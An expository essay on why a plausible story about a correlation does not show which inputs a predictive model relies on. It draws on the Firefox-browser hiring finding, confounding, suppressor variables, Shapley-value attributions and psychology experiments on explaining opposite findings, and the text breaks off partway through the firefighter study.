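# Plausible stories as tests of what a model relies on

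## A hiring finding about web browsers, and the questions it leaves open

A predictive model uses facts about a case, called inputs, to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a patient will recover or how long a new employee will stay. Most such models are now built by a program that searches past cases for patterns that go with the outcome, and nobody has to say in advance why a pattern should hold. The people who must approve or defend the model want some assurance that it works for good reasons. A common check is to pick an input and ask whether a sensible story connects it to the outcome. Income passes this check as a predictor of loan repayment, because people with more money find it easier to pay. If shoe size predicted repayment, most people would suspect that something was wrong with the model.

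A *plausible story* is an explanation of why an input and an outcome go together that sounds sensible to the person judging it. The story explains an *association*, which is a statistical link between the input and the outcome in the data, whatever produces it. *Reliance*, by contrast, is a property of a model. A model relies on an input if changing that input, with the other inputs held fixed, changes its output. People can easily move from a good story about an association to a belief about what some model relies on. A much-repeated finding about call-centre workers and their web browsers illustrates this, since the record includes the association and the story but no model.

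### The finding

Cornerstone OnDemand, which sells software for recruiting and retaining employees, studied about 50,000 people who had taken its 45-minute online assessment and then got customer-service or sales jobs in industries such as telecommunications, retail and hospitality. The assessment resembles a long personality test, and the system recorded which browser each person used. According to *People Who Use Firefox or Chrome Are Better Employees*, Government Executive's reprint of a March 2015 Atlantic article, people who used a browser they had to install, such as Firefox or Chrome, performed better and stayed in their jobs about 15% longer than people who used Internet Explorer or Safari, the defaults on Windows PCs and Macs. The figures were roughly the same for PC and Mac users, so the gap is not just a difference between PC and Mac buyers.

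Michael Housman, Cornerstone's chief analytics officer, suggested that someone who takes the time to install Firefox is an informed consumer who has made an active choice instead of accepting the default. But he said the research had not identified anything to suggest causality. He also said that Cornerstone's clients did not consider browser choice when hiring, because it would seem too intrusive. So no hiring model is known to have used the link.

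The finding is older than the 2015 article. Evolv, a workforce-data company that Cornerstone bought in 2014, was already publicising it in April 2013, when SiliconANGLE's *Big Data Says Always Trust an Ex-Con in your Call Center* (2013) gave the sample as 30,000 employees. City A.M.'s *Are algorithms the future of hiring?* attributes the 15% figure to Evolv and to 3 million data points from over 30,000 employees. Evolv's sample is probably the source of the number in the best-known account, by the organisational psychologist Adam Grant. Grant (2016), in *Originals*, describes more than 30,000 employees who handled calls for banks, airlines and mobile-phone companies, but in a conversation that Heleo published, he puts the number at over 50,000. Perhaps there were two analyses with the same main result, or one dataset that grew. The sources also differ on absences. In a press release from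 the summer of 2013, Evolv said that people with non-standard browsers missed 15% fewer days of work, while Grant's book says they are 19% less likely to miss work.

The browser analysis doesn't seem to have been published in a journal. Housman did co-author a 2015 paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, listed in the curriculum vitae of his co-author Cowgill (2016), but it is about hiring through employee referrals. The nearest thing to a published browser study is Evolv's quarterly report for clients and the press. Readers of the public accounts therefore can't tell whether "15% longer" compares averages or medians, how the analysts treated people who were still employed when the data ended, or whether they compared workers within the same employer and site or pooled everybody. The sample also contains only people who had already been hired, so the gap might be larger or smaller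 among applicants.

### A story that kept changing

The explanation has changed more than the numbers have. In April 2013, SiliconANGLE reported that Evolv was not sure why the link existed but speculated that it had to do with people who make informed decisions. A few months later, the company's press release presented the same finding as one about "tech-savvy" employees, who close more sales and follow company protocols better.

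When Grant heard Housman present the result at a conference, he also first thought that a technical advantage must explain it. His interviewer in Grant and Chokshi (2016), *How to Be Original and Make Big Ideas Happen*, said she would have thought the same. But Grant said that Housman had analyzed the data and the browser groups did not differ in typing speed or computer knowledge. Grant settled on initiative as the explanation. Internet Explorer and Safari come with the computer, whereas getting Chrome or Firefox means wondering whether there is something better and looking for it. In a public radio interview, Michigan Public's *How Do You Spot A Nonconformist?* (2016), he said that downloading a new browser would miss the point, since the browser is only a clue to the kind of person who rejects defaults.

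Scientific American's review of *Originals* gives the explanation without the earlier hedges. It states that Housman "concluded" that agents who used Internet Explorer approached their work as they approached their software, by relying on built-in scripts and routines. Housman had said a year earlier that nothing in the research suggested causality.

The technical-skill story was plausible enough that Evolv published it and two intelligent people came up with it unprompted, yet it did badly as soon as somebody compared it with measurements. Nobody has reported a similar check on the initiative story, which would require measuring initiative separately from browser choice. The lack of a refutation is therefore only weak evidence for the initiative story.

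### Four questions

Part of the trouble is that a sentence like "Firefox users stay longer because they show initiative" seems to settle several matters at once. At least four need separating:

1. Is there an association between the input and the outcome?
2. What causes the association?
3. Does a given model rely on the input?
4. Should it?

Finding out whether two things are associated requires counting, however plausible the story that links them. In Grant's account of the project, Housman expected people with a history of job-hopping to quit sooner, and it is easy to think of reasons why they would. But employees who had held five jobs in the past five years were no more likely to leave than those who had stayed in one. He then checked browser choice on a whim, expecting nothing because he assumed it was a matter of taste, and found an association that nobody had a story ready to explain.

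The initiative story is useful because it provides a possible cause, and an analyst cannot test a cause that nobody has thought of. Showing that it explains the finding better than other causes would require measuring it or running an experiment. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel ran an experiment in the same industry on a different question, whether an AI interviewer does better than a human one. It involved 70,000 job applicants, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, a podcast discussion of the paper, explains that the researchers randomly assigned call-centre applicants in the Philippines to an AI voice interview, a human interview or a choice between the two. Offers rose with the AI interviews, and retention rose in proportion. Because the assignment was random, differences in the applicants' characters are unlikely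 to explain these results.

The browser equivalent would be to lend applicants computers and choose the browser on each by coin toss. This would show whether using Firefox makes people stay, but it could not confirm the initiative story, which predicts that the assigned browser makes no difference.

Finding out whether a hiring model relies on the browser takes a different kind of evidence, because the story contains no information about any model. The test requires access to the model, though not a theory of why people install browsers. Someone enters the same applicant twice, changing only the browser, and compares the two outputs. This is an *intervention*, which means deliberately changing an input or an internal part of a model to see whether its output changes.

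Evolv's work on commuting shows that a model need not use an association found in the data. MIT Technology Review's *The Machine-Readable Workforce* (2013) described Xerox screening call-centre applicants with Evolv's software, which compared them with a profile of the ideal candidate, and listed a short commute as a must. Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, reports that Evolv found that distance from home predicted how long people stay, but left it out of its hiring algorithm because housing patterns are correlated with race and using distance might discriminate. The two accounts may describe the software at different dates, or the magazine may have mistaken a finding in the data for a screening rule. The association and the obvious explanation, that long journeys are tiring, are the same in both accounts, so an applicant who lived far away could not use them to work out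 whether the software had counted the distance.

Kim's example also shows why it is a separate question whether a model *should* rely on an input. Evolv had an association and a sensible explanation for it, and still thought that using it would be wrong. Cornerstone's clients had the milder objection that considering an applicant's browser was intrusive. Another reason not to rely on the browser is that the correlation may not last. When the technology forum Slashdot discussed the finding in April 2013, in *Browser Choice May Affect Your Job Prospects* (2013), one reader predicted that job seekers would all switch to Firefox and Chrome without acquiring whatever quality had made the earlier users good at the job. Other readers replied that an employer needs only the correlation, which is right as long as the correlation holds. Kim would have the law require employers to show more than a correlation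 when a model disadvantages a protected group. Selbst and Barocas criticise this proposal in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) for relying on intuition.

### Other accounts of the same 15%

Kim describes three ways to interpret the browser finding. Using a non-default browser might itself make an employee more dedicated, though she thinks this is unlikely. She thinks it more likely that some unobserved attribute leads people both to choose a non-default browser and to stay longer in their jobs. The relationship might also be a coincidence.

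Coincidence, in the sense of sampling luck, looks like the weakest of these. PA Life's *Firefox and Chrome users more committed at work* reports that nearly two-thirds of agents kept the default browser, so a sample of 30,000 people would split roughly into groups of 10,000 and 20,000. If the standard deviation of their lengths of stay is about as large as the average stay, as it would be if people left at a steady rate, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 1.2% of the average stay. A gap of 15% is about twelve standard errors, and an analyst could search thousands of variables without finding one that large by luck.

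The calculation assumes that workers are independent of one another, but they are not. People at one call centre share a manager, a pay scale and a local job market, and may have taken the assessment in the same room on identical computers. If the analysts pooled sites, a few large employers with low turnover and many Chrome users could create much of the gap. That would be an example of Kim's unobserved attribute rather than luck, though the attribute would belong to the workplace.

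Such a factor is usually called a *confounder*. It affects both the input and the outcome, which makes them correlate. Confounding can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Kim imagines a researcher who finds that people who served in the military perform worse in managerial jobs. If recruits have less education than other people, and education helps in those jobs, comparing people with similar education may show that those who served perform better.

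Housman's own theory is also a confounding story, though retellings tend to omit this. He proposes that a disposition to make active choices leads people both to install Firefox and to stay in their jobs, and that the browser itself has no effect. The browser would then be a *proxy*, a measured input that stands in for something unmeasured, and the disagreement is over what that something is.

Slashdot's readers had several suggestions within hours, some of them jokes. One proposed that the third factor was not being an idiot. Others questioned whether the recorded browser reflects a choice. A man with a repair shop said that 99% of his customers with Chrome claimed not to know how they had got it, since it comes bundled with other programs. That figure is an exaggeration, but if even a good fraction of Chrome users never chose Chrome, the "active choice" explanation doesn't apply to them.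 Another reader asked how the analysts told people who had installed a browser from those whose boyfriends or brothers had done it for them. One was stuck with an old version of Internet Explorer on a machine where installing Firefox was a sackable offence. Another, a Firefox user, had borrowed his wife's Windows laptop to apply for jobs because so many company websites worked properly only in Internet Explorer, so in data like Cornerstone's he would count as someone who accepts defaults.

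Some of these accounts conflict with the facts. One reader suggested that staying in a job affects browser choice, because people get bored and start playing with browsers. That can't explain Cornerstone's data, because people took the assessment before they started the job.

Working from home is a more serious candidate explanation. A few lines above the browser finding in its press release, Evolv reported that the median tenure of employees who work at home is 28% higher than that of their colleagues, but it did not connect the two findings. People who take home-based jobs will often have their own computer and can install what they like on it, so home working could increase both the use of Chrome and the length of stay. It might well explain part of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if the two browser groups were very different. Treating the medians as averages, home working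 alone would produce a 15% difference only if home workers' share of the Firefox and Chrome group exceeded their share of the other group by more than 50 percentage points.

None of this refutes the initiative story, which could be true alongside several of the others. But that story was far easier to produce than to support, and the opposite result could have been explained just as readily. One forum commenter joked that still being on Internet Explorer 6 shows incredible staying power and loyalty, which could have been the story if the figures had come out the other way.

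### An invented example: who owns the computer

Unlike real data, an invented case includes the right answer, so readers can see exactly where the story goes wrong.

Suppose a company has hired 1,000 people. Half applied on their own computers, and 70% of them used a non-default browser. The other half applied on shared machines in libraries and job centres, where installing software is harder, and only 20% of them used a non-default browser. Suppose also that having a computer at home makes the job easier to keep for some reason, so that 60% of the owners are still there after a year, compared with 40% of the people who used shared machines. Within each group, the choice of browser makes no difference to whether someone stays.

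| Group | Browser | Hired | Still there after a year | Share who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own computer | Non-default | 350 | 210 | 60% |
| Own computer | Default | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| Shared machine | Non-default | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Shared machine | Default | 400 | 160 | 40% |

Across both groups, 250 of the 450 users of non-default browsers stay (55.6%), as do 250 of the 550 users of default browsers (45.5%). Computer ownership is the confounder, and it accounts for the entire ten-point gap, because owners stay longer and make up 78% of the non-default users but only 27% of the default users. An analyst who saw only the overall figures could tell Housman's story about them, and it would sound as sensible as it did in 2015, even though this example is set up so that the story is false.

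Suppose next that the company uses a model with one input, computer ownership. It gives every owner a 60% chance of staying and everyone else a 40% chance. The output for an owner who uses Firefox is 60%, and it stays at 60% if we change only the browser to Internet Explorer, so the model does not rely on the browser.

An auditor could easily miss this. If she sorts the applicants by browser and averages the model's estimates, she gets 55.6% for the non-default group and 45.5% for the default group, the same gap as in the staff records. The model would seem to give applicants higher estimates because they use Firefox. In fact, the averages differ because the people in the two groups differ in other ways, and only the intervention, changing the browser for the same applicant, shows this.

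A second company might never have recorded who owned a computer. Its model uses only the browser, and estimates a 55.6% chance of staying for users of non-default browsers and 45.5% for everyone else. This model does rely on the browser, as a proxy for ownership, even though the browser doesn't affect whether anyone stays. It is also slightly less accurate. If each company predicts that a person will stay whenever the estimate is above one half, the ownership model is correct for 600 of the 1,000 people and the browser model for 550.

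The difference between the models grows if, for example, the libraries and job centres make Firefox the only browser on their machines. The next 500 applicants from those machines will be as likely to leave as before, and the ownership model still gives them 40%, but the browser model now gives all of them 55.6%.

Explanations of these models can be judged by two standards, which give different results in this case. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it describes what produced the model's output. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat faithfulness as the key property that researchers in language processing have asked of an explanation, but argue that it is incomplete without attention to how people understand the explanation. People readily attribute human-like intentions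 to a model. If a translation system always renders "doctor" in the masculine, a user may think the system believes that all doctors are men, although it has no system of beliefs.

"The model favours applicants who show initiative by installing their own browser" is a plausible explanation of either company's model. It is entirely unfaithful to the ownership model, which doesn't take the browser as an input. It is partly right about the browser model, because the browser does affect the output, but initiative is not part of the calculation and, in this invented company, has nothing to do with why people stay. A manager who finds the explanation convincing still can't tell which of the two models the company is running.

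## Why a correlation and a good story do not show which inputs a model uses

The manager in the invented company could tell which input the model uses by reading its list of inputs, since one model takes only computer ownership and the other only the browser. Most models take many more inputs, and a list doesn't show how much each one matters. The model's record on past cases often doesn't show it either, because inputs tend to be correlated, and models that use them very differently can then give the same answers.

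### Different models with the same predictions

Two thermometers hang side by side in a greenhouse. Their readings, x1 and x2, were equal on every day in the *training data*, the past cases from which a program builds a model. Three models of the greenhouse temperature fit these data equally well. The first outputs x1, the second outputs x2, and the third outputs their average. When both thermometers read 20, all three models output 20, so more days with equal readings cannot distinguish them. Entering 30 for x1 while leaving x2 at 20 is an intervention that reveals the difference, because the models then output 30, 20 and 25.

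No story about greenhouses could show which thermometer the model uses, because any reason to trust the first is an equally good reason to trust the second.

Real inputs rarely match exactly, but they often overlap. An analyst choosing five of thirty inputs has 142,506 possible sets, and if the inputs overlap, models built on many of these sets may predict about equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Breiman (2001) introduced the name in *Statistical Modeling*, which criticises statisticians for assuming that a given random process produced their data. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) restates the consequence for these statisticians, who can't determine which model generated the data if many different models are equally good.

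Someone with access to a particular model is better placed to find out which inputs it uses, because she can test it directly. But what she learns may not hold for another model, even one that is just as accurate.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how much similarly accurate models can differ in their reliance on an input or group of inputs. They scramble the input by giving each case the value from some other case, then divide the model's average error after scrambling by its average error before. A value of 1 means scrambling makes no difference to the error, and a value of 2 means the error doubles. They then look for the lowest and highest values among all models of a given type whose error is within a chosen margin of a good reference model's.

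They applied this to COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, so they studied models that predict its violence scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with an error at most roughly a tenth above the reference model's. For race and sex together, the range was 1.00 to 1.56. Some models could therefore reproduce the scores well without race or sex, while scrambling the two might raise the error of others by as much as 56%. For age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony, the range was 1.77 to 3.61.

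The figures for race and sex do not show whether a particular model relies on them. The range for age, prior offences and the felony charge has a lower end well above 1, so every good model of this type must rely on those three inputs taken together. We can conclude this without inspecting the model. To extend the conclusion to COMPAS, Fisher and colleagues must assume that their set includes a good model that relies on these inputs as much as COMPAS does, whether COMPAS uses them directly or through proxies.

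Chance in training can decide which of the equally good models people get. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on new cases of the same kind. It begins with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns, the daily transmission rate and the number of days people stay infectious. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the infectious period. A transmission rate of 0.3 with a ten-day infectious period gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a rate of 0.7 with a two-day period. Both accounts sound reasonable and fit the early counts equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and less than 5% in the second.

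Their hospital example is about inputs and uses the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. They used three kinds of neural network and five *random seeds* for each. A seed is an arbitrary number that fixes chance elements of training, such as the network's starting values. All 15 models scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on the researchers' accuracy measure.

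The team then moved each patient's history in the test records to a different time of day. In a further test, they also removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Both changes mostly affect traces of how a hospital runs, since staff take routine blood samples in the morning and order extra ones for patients who need closer watching. However, changing the time of day can also affect medical information, because kidney function varies over the day. Accuracy fell, and the models' scores became more spread out. Two networks that differed only in their seeds responded very differently, and most of the decisions that flipped in one did not flip in the other.

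The timing of a blood test could plausibly predict kidney trouble, because a sample taken at 3 a.m. suggests that a doctor was worried. This story is equally plausible for all 15 models, although they rely on timing and test orders to different degrees. It would sound just as plausible for another model that the team trained without time stamps and that was equally accurate in a preliminary test.

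D'Amour and colleagues found something similar in genetics, with much simpler models. They built 1,000 scores that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so the team grouped them into clusters and varied which variant each score used from each cluster. The scores were about equally accurate for British participants in UK Biobank, a large medical database. Their accuracy varied much more for "non-British" participants, and a score's accuracy in one group hardly predicted its accuracy in the other (rank correlation 0.135). A geneticist could probably find a reason why any one of the chosen variants should affect the eye, and the accuracy figures for British participants would not contradict it.

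### Inputs that help without being related to the outcome

A model may also need an input that has no association with the outcome at all. Imagine a shop that wants to know how much honey is in each jar without opening it. It has the weight of the full jar, x1, and the weight of the same jar when it was empty, x2. Let z be the weight of the honey and n the weight of the glass, and suppose that they are independent, so that heavy jars contain neither more nor less honey than light ones. Then:

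x1 = z + n

x2 = n

x1 − x2 = z

The model x1 − x2 gives the exact amount of honey. Its coefficient for x2 (the number it multiplies x2 by) is −1, so each extra gram the empty jar weighs lowers the output by a gram.

The coefficient for the glass is negative because x1 includes the weight of the glass, which the model has to subtract. Somebody who saw only the coefficients might say that heavy jars hold less honey because thick glass leaves less room inside. That story is sensible but false, because the weight of the glass is uncorrelated with the weight of the honey.

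Statisticians call an input like x2 a *suppressor variable*. It is useless on its own but can greatly improve a prediction when combined with another input. If honey and glass vary equally from jar to jar, the best linear estimate from x1 alone leaves half the variance in the honey unexplained, and adding x2 explains the rest. A reviewer who removed every input that lacked an association with the honey, or lacked a believable story, would remove x2 and make the model much worse.

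The algebra follows an example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014), a paper about brain recordings. A model of such recordings may give a large coefficient to a sensor that picks up only noise, because the model can use that sensor to subtract the noise from other sensors' signals. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue therefore could not safely use the coefficients to find where a brain function originates.

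*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but equally common among old and young people. Since typical blood pressure depends on age, a good model adjusts for age and so gives it a coefficient. If blood pressure rises with age and high pressure goes with the disease, that coefficient is negative. One doctor might explain this by saying that people who reach old age are unusually robust, and another might reject the model because everybody knows that age makes people ill. Both would be wrong, because the coefficient only adjusts for the effect of age on blood pressure. A patient might also be told, correctly, that the model would give her a lower risk score if she were older and had the same blood pressure, but getting older won't lower her risk.

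The same paper applies this to fairness. A model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex may be using it against people, or may only be using it to remove the part of another input that varies with sex.

Researchers disagree about whether a *feature attribution* method, which gives each input a share of the credit for a model's output, is wrong to give credit to a suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important input as one that is statistically dependent on the outcome, and finds that many popular methods do badly by that standard. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) treats credit for suppressors as an error to be reduced. But *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that even the coefficients of the best possible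 classifier fail the standard, so the problem exists before anyone applies an explanation method.

Crediting x2 is correct if the question is what the model relies on, because changing x2 changes the output. It is a mistake to read that credit as a fact about honey. The hiring example showed the opposite case, in which the ownership model ignored the browser even though browser choice was associated with staying.

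### Two ways of sharing out the credit

One of the most popular attribution methods comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose the players join the team one at a time. A player's *Shapley value* is how much the winnings rise when that player joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. Analysts apply the rule to a model by treating its inputs as the players and its output as the winnings.

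They then have to decide what output to record when only some of the inputs are known, since the model can't run with the others blank. The *observational* version averages the output over the values the missing inputs usually take alongside the known values. The *interventional* version averages over the values the missing inputs take in the whole population, regardless of the known inputs.

The choice makes a difference even for a very simple model. Let the model output x1 and ignore x2. Both inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is r. Someone who knows only x2 will then expect x1 to be r·x2 on average. The recorded outputs are:

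| Inputs that have joined | Observational | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | x1 | x1 |
| x2 only | r·x2 | 0 |
| Both | x1 | x1 |

The two inputs can be added in either order. In the observational version, adding x2 first moves the recorded output from 0 to r·x2, while adding it after x1 leaves the output at x1. The average of these two changes, r·x2/2, is credited to x2 even though the model never uses it. The rest, x1 − r·x2/2, goes to x1. In the interventional version, adding x2 changes nothing in either order, so x2 gets zero credit and x1 gets all of it.

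When both inputs equal 1, the output is 1. If r is 0.8, the observational version gives 0.6 of that to x1 and 0.4 to x2, while the interventional version gives all of it to x1. An analyst who saw x2 get 40% of the credit could easily think of a reason for the model to use it, but changing x2 would not change the output.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, regard the observational version as a mistake. They distinguish a fact about an object or person from the number entered into the algorithm. The facts may affect one another in complicated ways, but the numbers affect only the output, so an analyst can change one number without changing the rest. An input's contribution is therefore the effect of intervening on its number, and measuring it requires no theory of how the facts are related. In their simplest example, x1 and x2 are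 always equal, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model again outputs x1. The observational version gives x2 half the credit, although the model ignores it.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend both versions, for different purposes. Using US health survey data on 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years, with age, income, blood pressure and waist size as inputs. Body mass index was not an input, but the observational version still gave it credit because it is correlated with the inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest this might help an auditor discover that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive trait its builders deliberately left out.

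To explain a loan decision to an applicant, they prefer the interventional version. They trained a model on loan records, then replaced hypothetical applicants' values with the average, one input at a time, starting with the input given the most credit. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. This is unsurprising, since in a linear model the interventional credit is exactly the change in output from replacing an average value with the applicant's own. But the test shows what applicants would lose by following the observational ranking, which can direct them to change inputs that don't affect the prediction.

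The observational version did better when the aim was to learn about the world. The researchers took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a type of model that tends to select a few genes from each correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one because it also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. But the interventional ranking did about as well with a type of model that spreads its coefficients across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours.

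The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since both support the interventional version for finding out what a model relies on. Chen and colleagues think most uses of explanation methods have this aim. However, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice of version as a source of controversy.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version of Shapley values that accounts for how changing one fact would change others, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) also argues that measuring importance needs causal context. With the causal version, x2 in the example above gets a credit of r·x2/2 if it causes x1, and none if x1 causes x2 or if a confounder causes both. The analyst has to assume one of these causal stories before calculating the credit, so the credit can't be evidence for that story.

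### What an attribution cannot guarantee

The interventional version gives no credit to an unused input. It doesn't follow that an input with no credit is unused, or that raising an input with positive credit would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for flexible models such conclusions may be no better than guesses. Their theorems apply to any attribution method with two properties:

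- *Completeness*: the credits add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a set of comparison cases, the *baseline*.
- *Linearity*: if the model just adds together separate functions of each input, each input gets the credit it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, has both properties, and so does another popular method, Integrated Gradients.

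For example, a lender's model might have income as its only input. It gives an applicant who earns £30,000 a 60% chance of repaying, and its average estimate for the comparison cases is 50%. By completeness, the 10-point difference must be attributed to income. That doesn't tell the applicant whether earning £31,000 would help. At that income, one such model might raise her estimate to 61% and another might lower it to 59%. Income gets the same 10 points in both as long as both average 50% over the comparison cases, most of which have quite different incomes.

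The general proof needs two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around its present value, and some comparison cases lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Second, the type of model is flexible enough to follow any pattern within that range and to vary as needed outside it, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. Then, for any two patterns a user wants to tell apart, there are two models that follow different ones but have exactly the same credits.

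The theorem puts this in terms of a test. Take any rule that uses only the credits to decide whether the output falls or rises as the input increases. Its *sensitivity* is its lowest probability of answering "falls" for any model whose output does fall. Its *specificity* is its lowest probability of answering "rises" for any model whose output does rise. For every such rule:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

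Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but a method might still do well on the models people actually build. Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. First, they studied a family of one-input curves too simple for the main theorem to cover, and found that the sign of the credit is wrong for at least a quarter of them. Second, they trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether the credits show which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output is sensitive to an input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the case did better on some of the five tabular datasets, but not on the three image datasets. The image experiments were a harsh test because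 they treated each pixel as a separate input, while people usually want to know about an object or a region.

Some researchers draw conclusions that the theorems undermine. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. Those rules may have had no effect, but the Shapley values alone do not show this.

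If the model is linear, the credits do show how it behaves. For a small enough change to an input, the slope of the output at the input's current value is reliable. For larger changes, one can try them and look at the output. Suppose the output never moves by more than the input does, and we want to know whether changing an input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random trials will detect such an effect with a probability of about 92% and will never give a false positive. Checking ten inputs in combination takes roughly 20,000 trials, and the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

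### Where changing the inputs falls short

One weakness of direct trials is that they can create cases that never occur. If the full honey jar weighs 500 grams and somebody changes x2, the weight of the empty jar, to 600 grams, the model gives −100 grams of honey. The trial correctly shows that the model relies on x2, but nobody would judge the model by its answer to an impossible case.

The outputs of more flexible models on impossible inputs may be close to arbitrary. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, point out that models fitted to the same data, and equally accurate on a test set, give different outputs in regions where they had no data. They compare probing a model there to asking a five-year-old about algebraic topology. They accept that strange inputs are useful for finding bugs and checking robustness, but they think that for most other purposes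 people want to know how a model behaves on the kinds of cases it can reasonably be expected to handle.

Fisher and colleagues suggest keeping cases realistic by scrambling an input only among cases that match on the other inputs. To find out how much a model of promotion relies on wealth as distinct from age, an analyst would exchange wealth figures only between people of the same age. However, matching cases become rare when there are many inputs, and the test also measures something different. In the greenhouse, any two days that match on x2 also match on x1, so exchanging the x1 readings changes nothing. The test would therefore show no reliance on x1 even for the model that outputs only x1.

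Whether that is the right answer depends on what might happen later. While both thermometers work, it makes no practical difference which one the model uses. If the first one breaks and sticks at 30, readings of 30 and 20 together become common, and the unrealistic trial is useful because it shows what the model does with them.

Changing one input at a time can also miss reliance on a trait that isn't an input. For example, a model might reject applicants who meet at least two of three conditions: they live in a certain district, they went to one of certain schools, or they speak a certain language at home. Each condition is a proxy for ethnicity. If an applicant meets all three, changing any one leaves two in place, so the model still rejects her, even though the three facts together decide the result.

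An auditor who suspected this could change the three facts together. Without that suspicion, she would have more than a billion groups of inputs to consider, since thirty inputs can form that many. She would also need to know what values to enter. Ethnicity is not an input, so she can't type in a different one. To work out how the application would have looked for someone of another ethnicity, she would need a causal theory of how ethnicity affects things such as where people live and what they study. The observational credit that Chen and colleagues recommend for finding hidden dependence avoids this step, but it can't distinguish a trait that the model tracks through proxies from one that is only correlated with a useful input.

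Fisher and colleagues faced a version of this problem with COMPAS. Prior misdemeanour convictions may be a reasonable guide to the risk of reoffending, but they may also be a proxy for race, because arrest rates are disproportionate, particularly for misdemeanours and drug offences. Changing the number of convictions in a defendant's file would show how much a model relies on that number, but not whether the number was informative because of the defendant's conduct or because of how the police had treated people of the defendant's race.

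## Experiments in which people explain a finding and its opposite

The two explanations of why prior convictions predict reoffending, one about conduct and one about policing, give different causes for the same association. People can also explain the opposite association. A *reverse explanation* is an equally plausible story for the opposite of the reported finding. If people can usually produce one, being able to explain the reported finding is weak evidence that it is true.

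The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld gave the best-known demonstration in *The American Soldier* (1949), his review of the first two volumes of a four-volume work of the same name, which grew out of research for the US military in the Second World War. He listed several findings with ready explanations for them. Grogan-Kaylor, in *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer*, reprints three, including this one: "Better educated men showed more psycho-neurotic symptoms than those with less education." A retelling on Read the Sequences, a site that collects Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, gives a ready explanation, that intellectuals are less prepared for the stress of battle than street-smart people.

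Lazarsfeld asked why anyone should spend so much money and energy to establish such obvious facts. He then revealed that the researchers had found the opposite of every item on the list. The less educated men, for example, had shown more symptoms. Most readers can explain that too, perhaps by supposing that education helps people make sense of a frightening situation.

One reader who commented on the LessWrong version of Yudkowsky's essay, *Hindsight Devalues Science*, admitted to instantly believing most of the items on Lazarsfeld's list. But the list is a demonstration, not an experiment. Lazarsfeld chose the items himself and told his readers they were true. Nobody counted how many readers believed them, or showed the real findings to a second group for comparison.

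### Two opposite lessons about firefighters

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, ran two experiments with Stanford undergraduates. They gave one group a finding and another group its opposite, then compared what each came to believe. They also tested what happened to those beliefs when the students learned that the evidence was invented.

In the first experiment, 60 students read case studies of two firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful. Each case study gave background details and the firefighter's answers to five dilemmas, each a choice between a risky option and a cautious one. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker for half the students and the cautious one for the rest. The students worked out the relationship between risk-taking and success and then wrote a page explaining it.

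Students in both groups found reasons for what they had learned. Those who had learned that risk-taking helps often described a firefighter who braves danger to save people from a burning building, while his timid colleague stands by and people die. Those who had learned the opposite often described a firefighter who weighs the risks before acting decisively, while his colleague rushes in and endangers everyone.

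The experimenters then told two-thirds of the students that the evidence was fictitious. They explained that they had randomly assigned each student to discover one relationship or the other, and that they did not know which was true. They asked the students to answer the remaining questions from their own beliefs. Another ten students answered these questions without having learned which firefighter had succeeded or explained anything.

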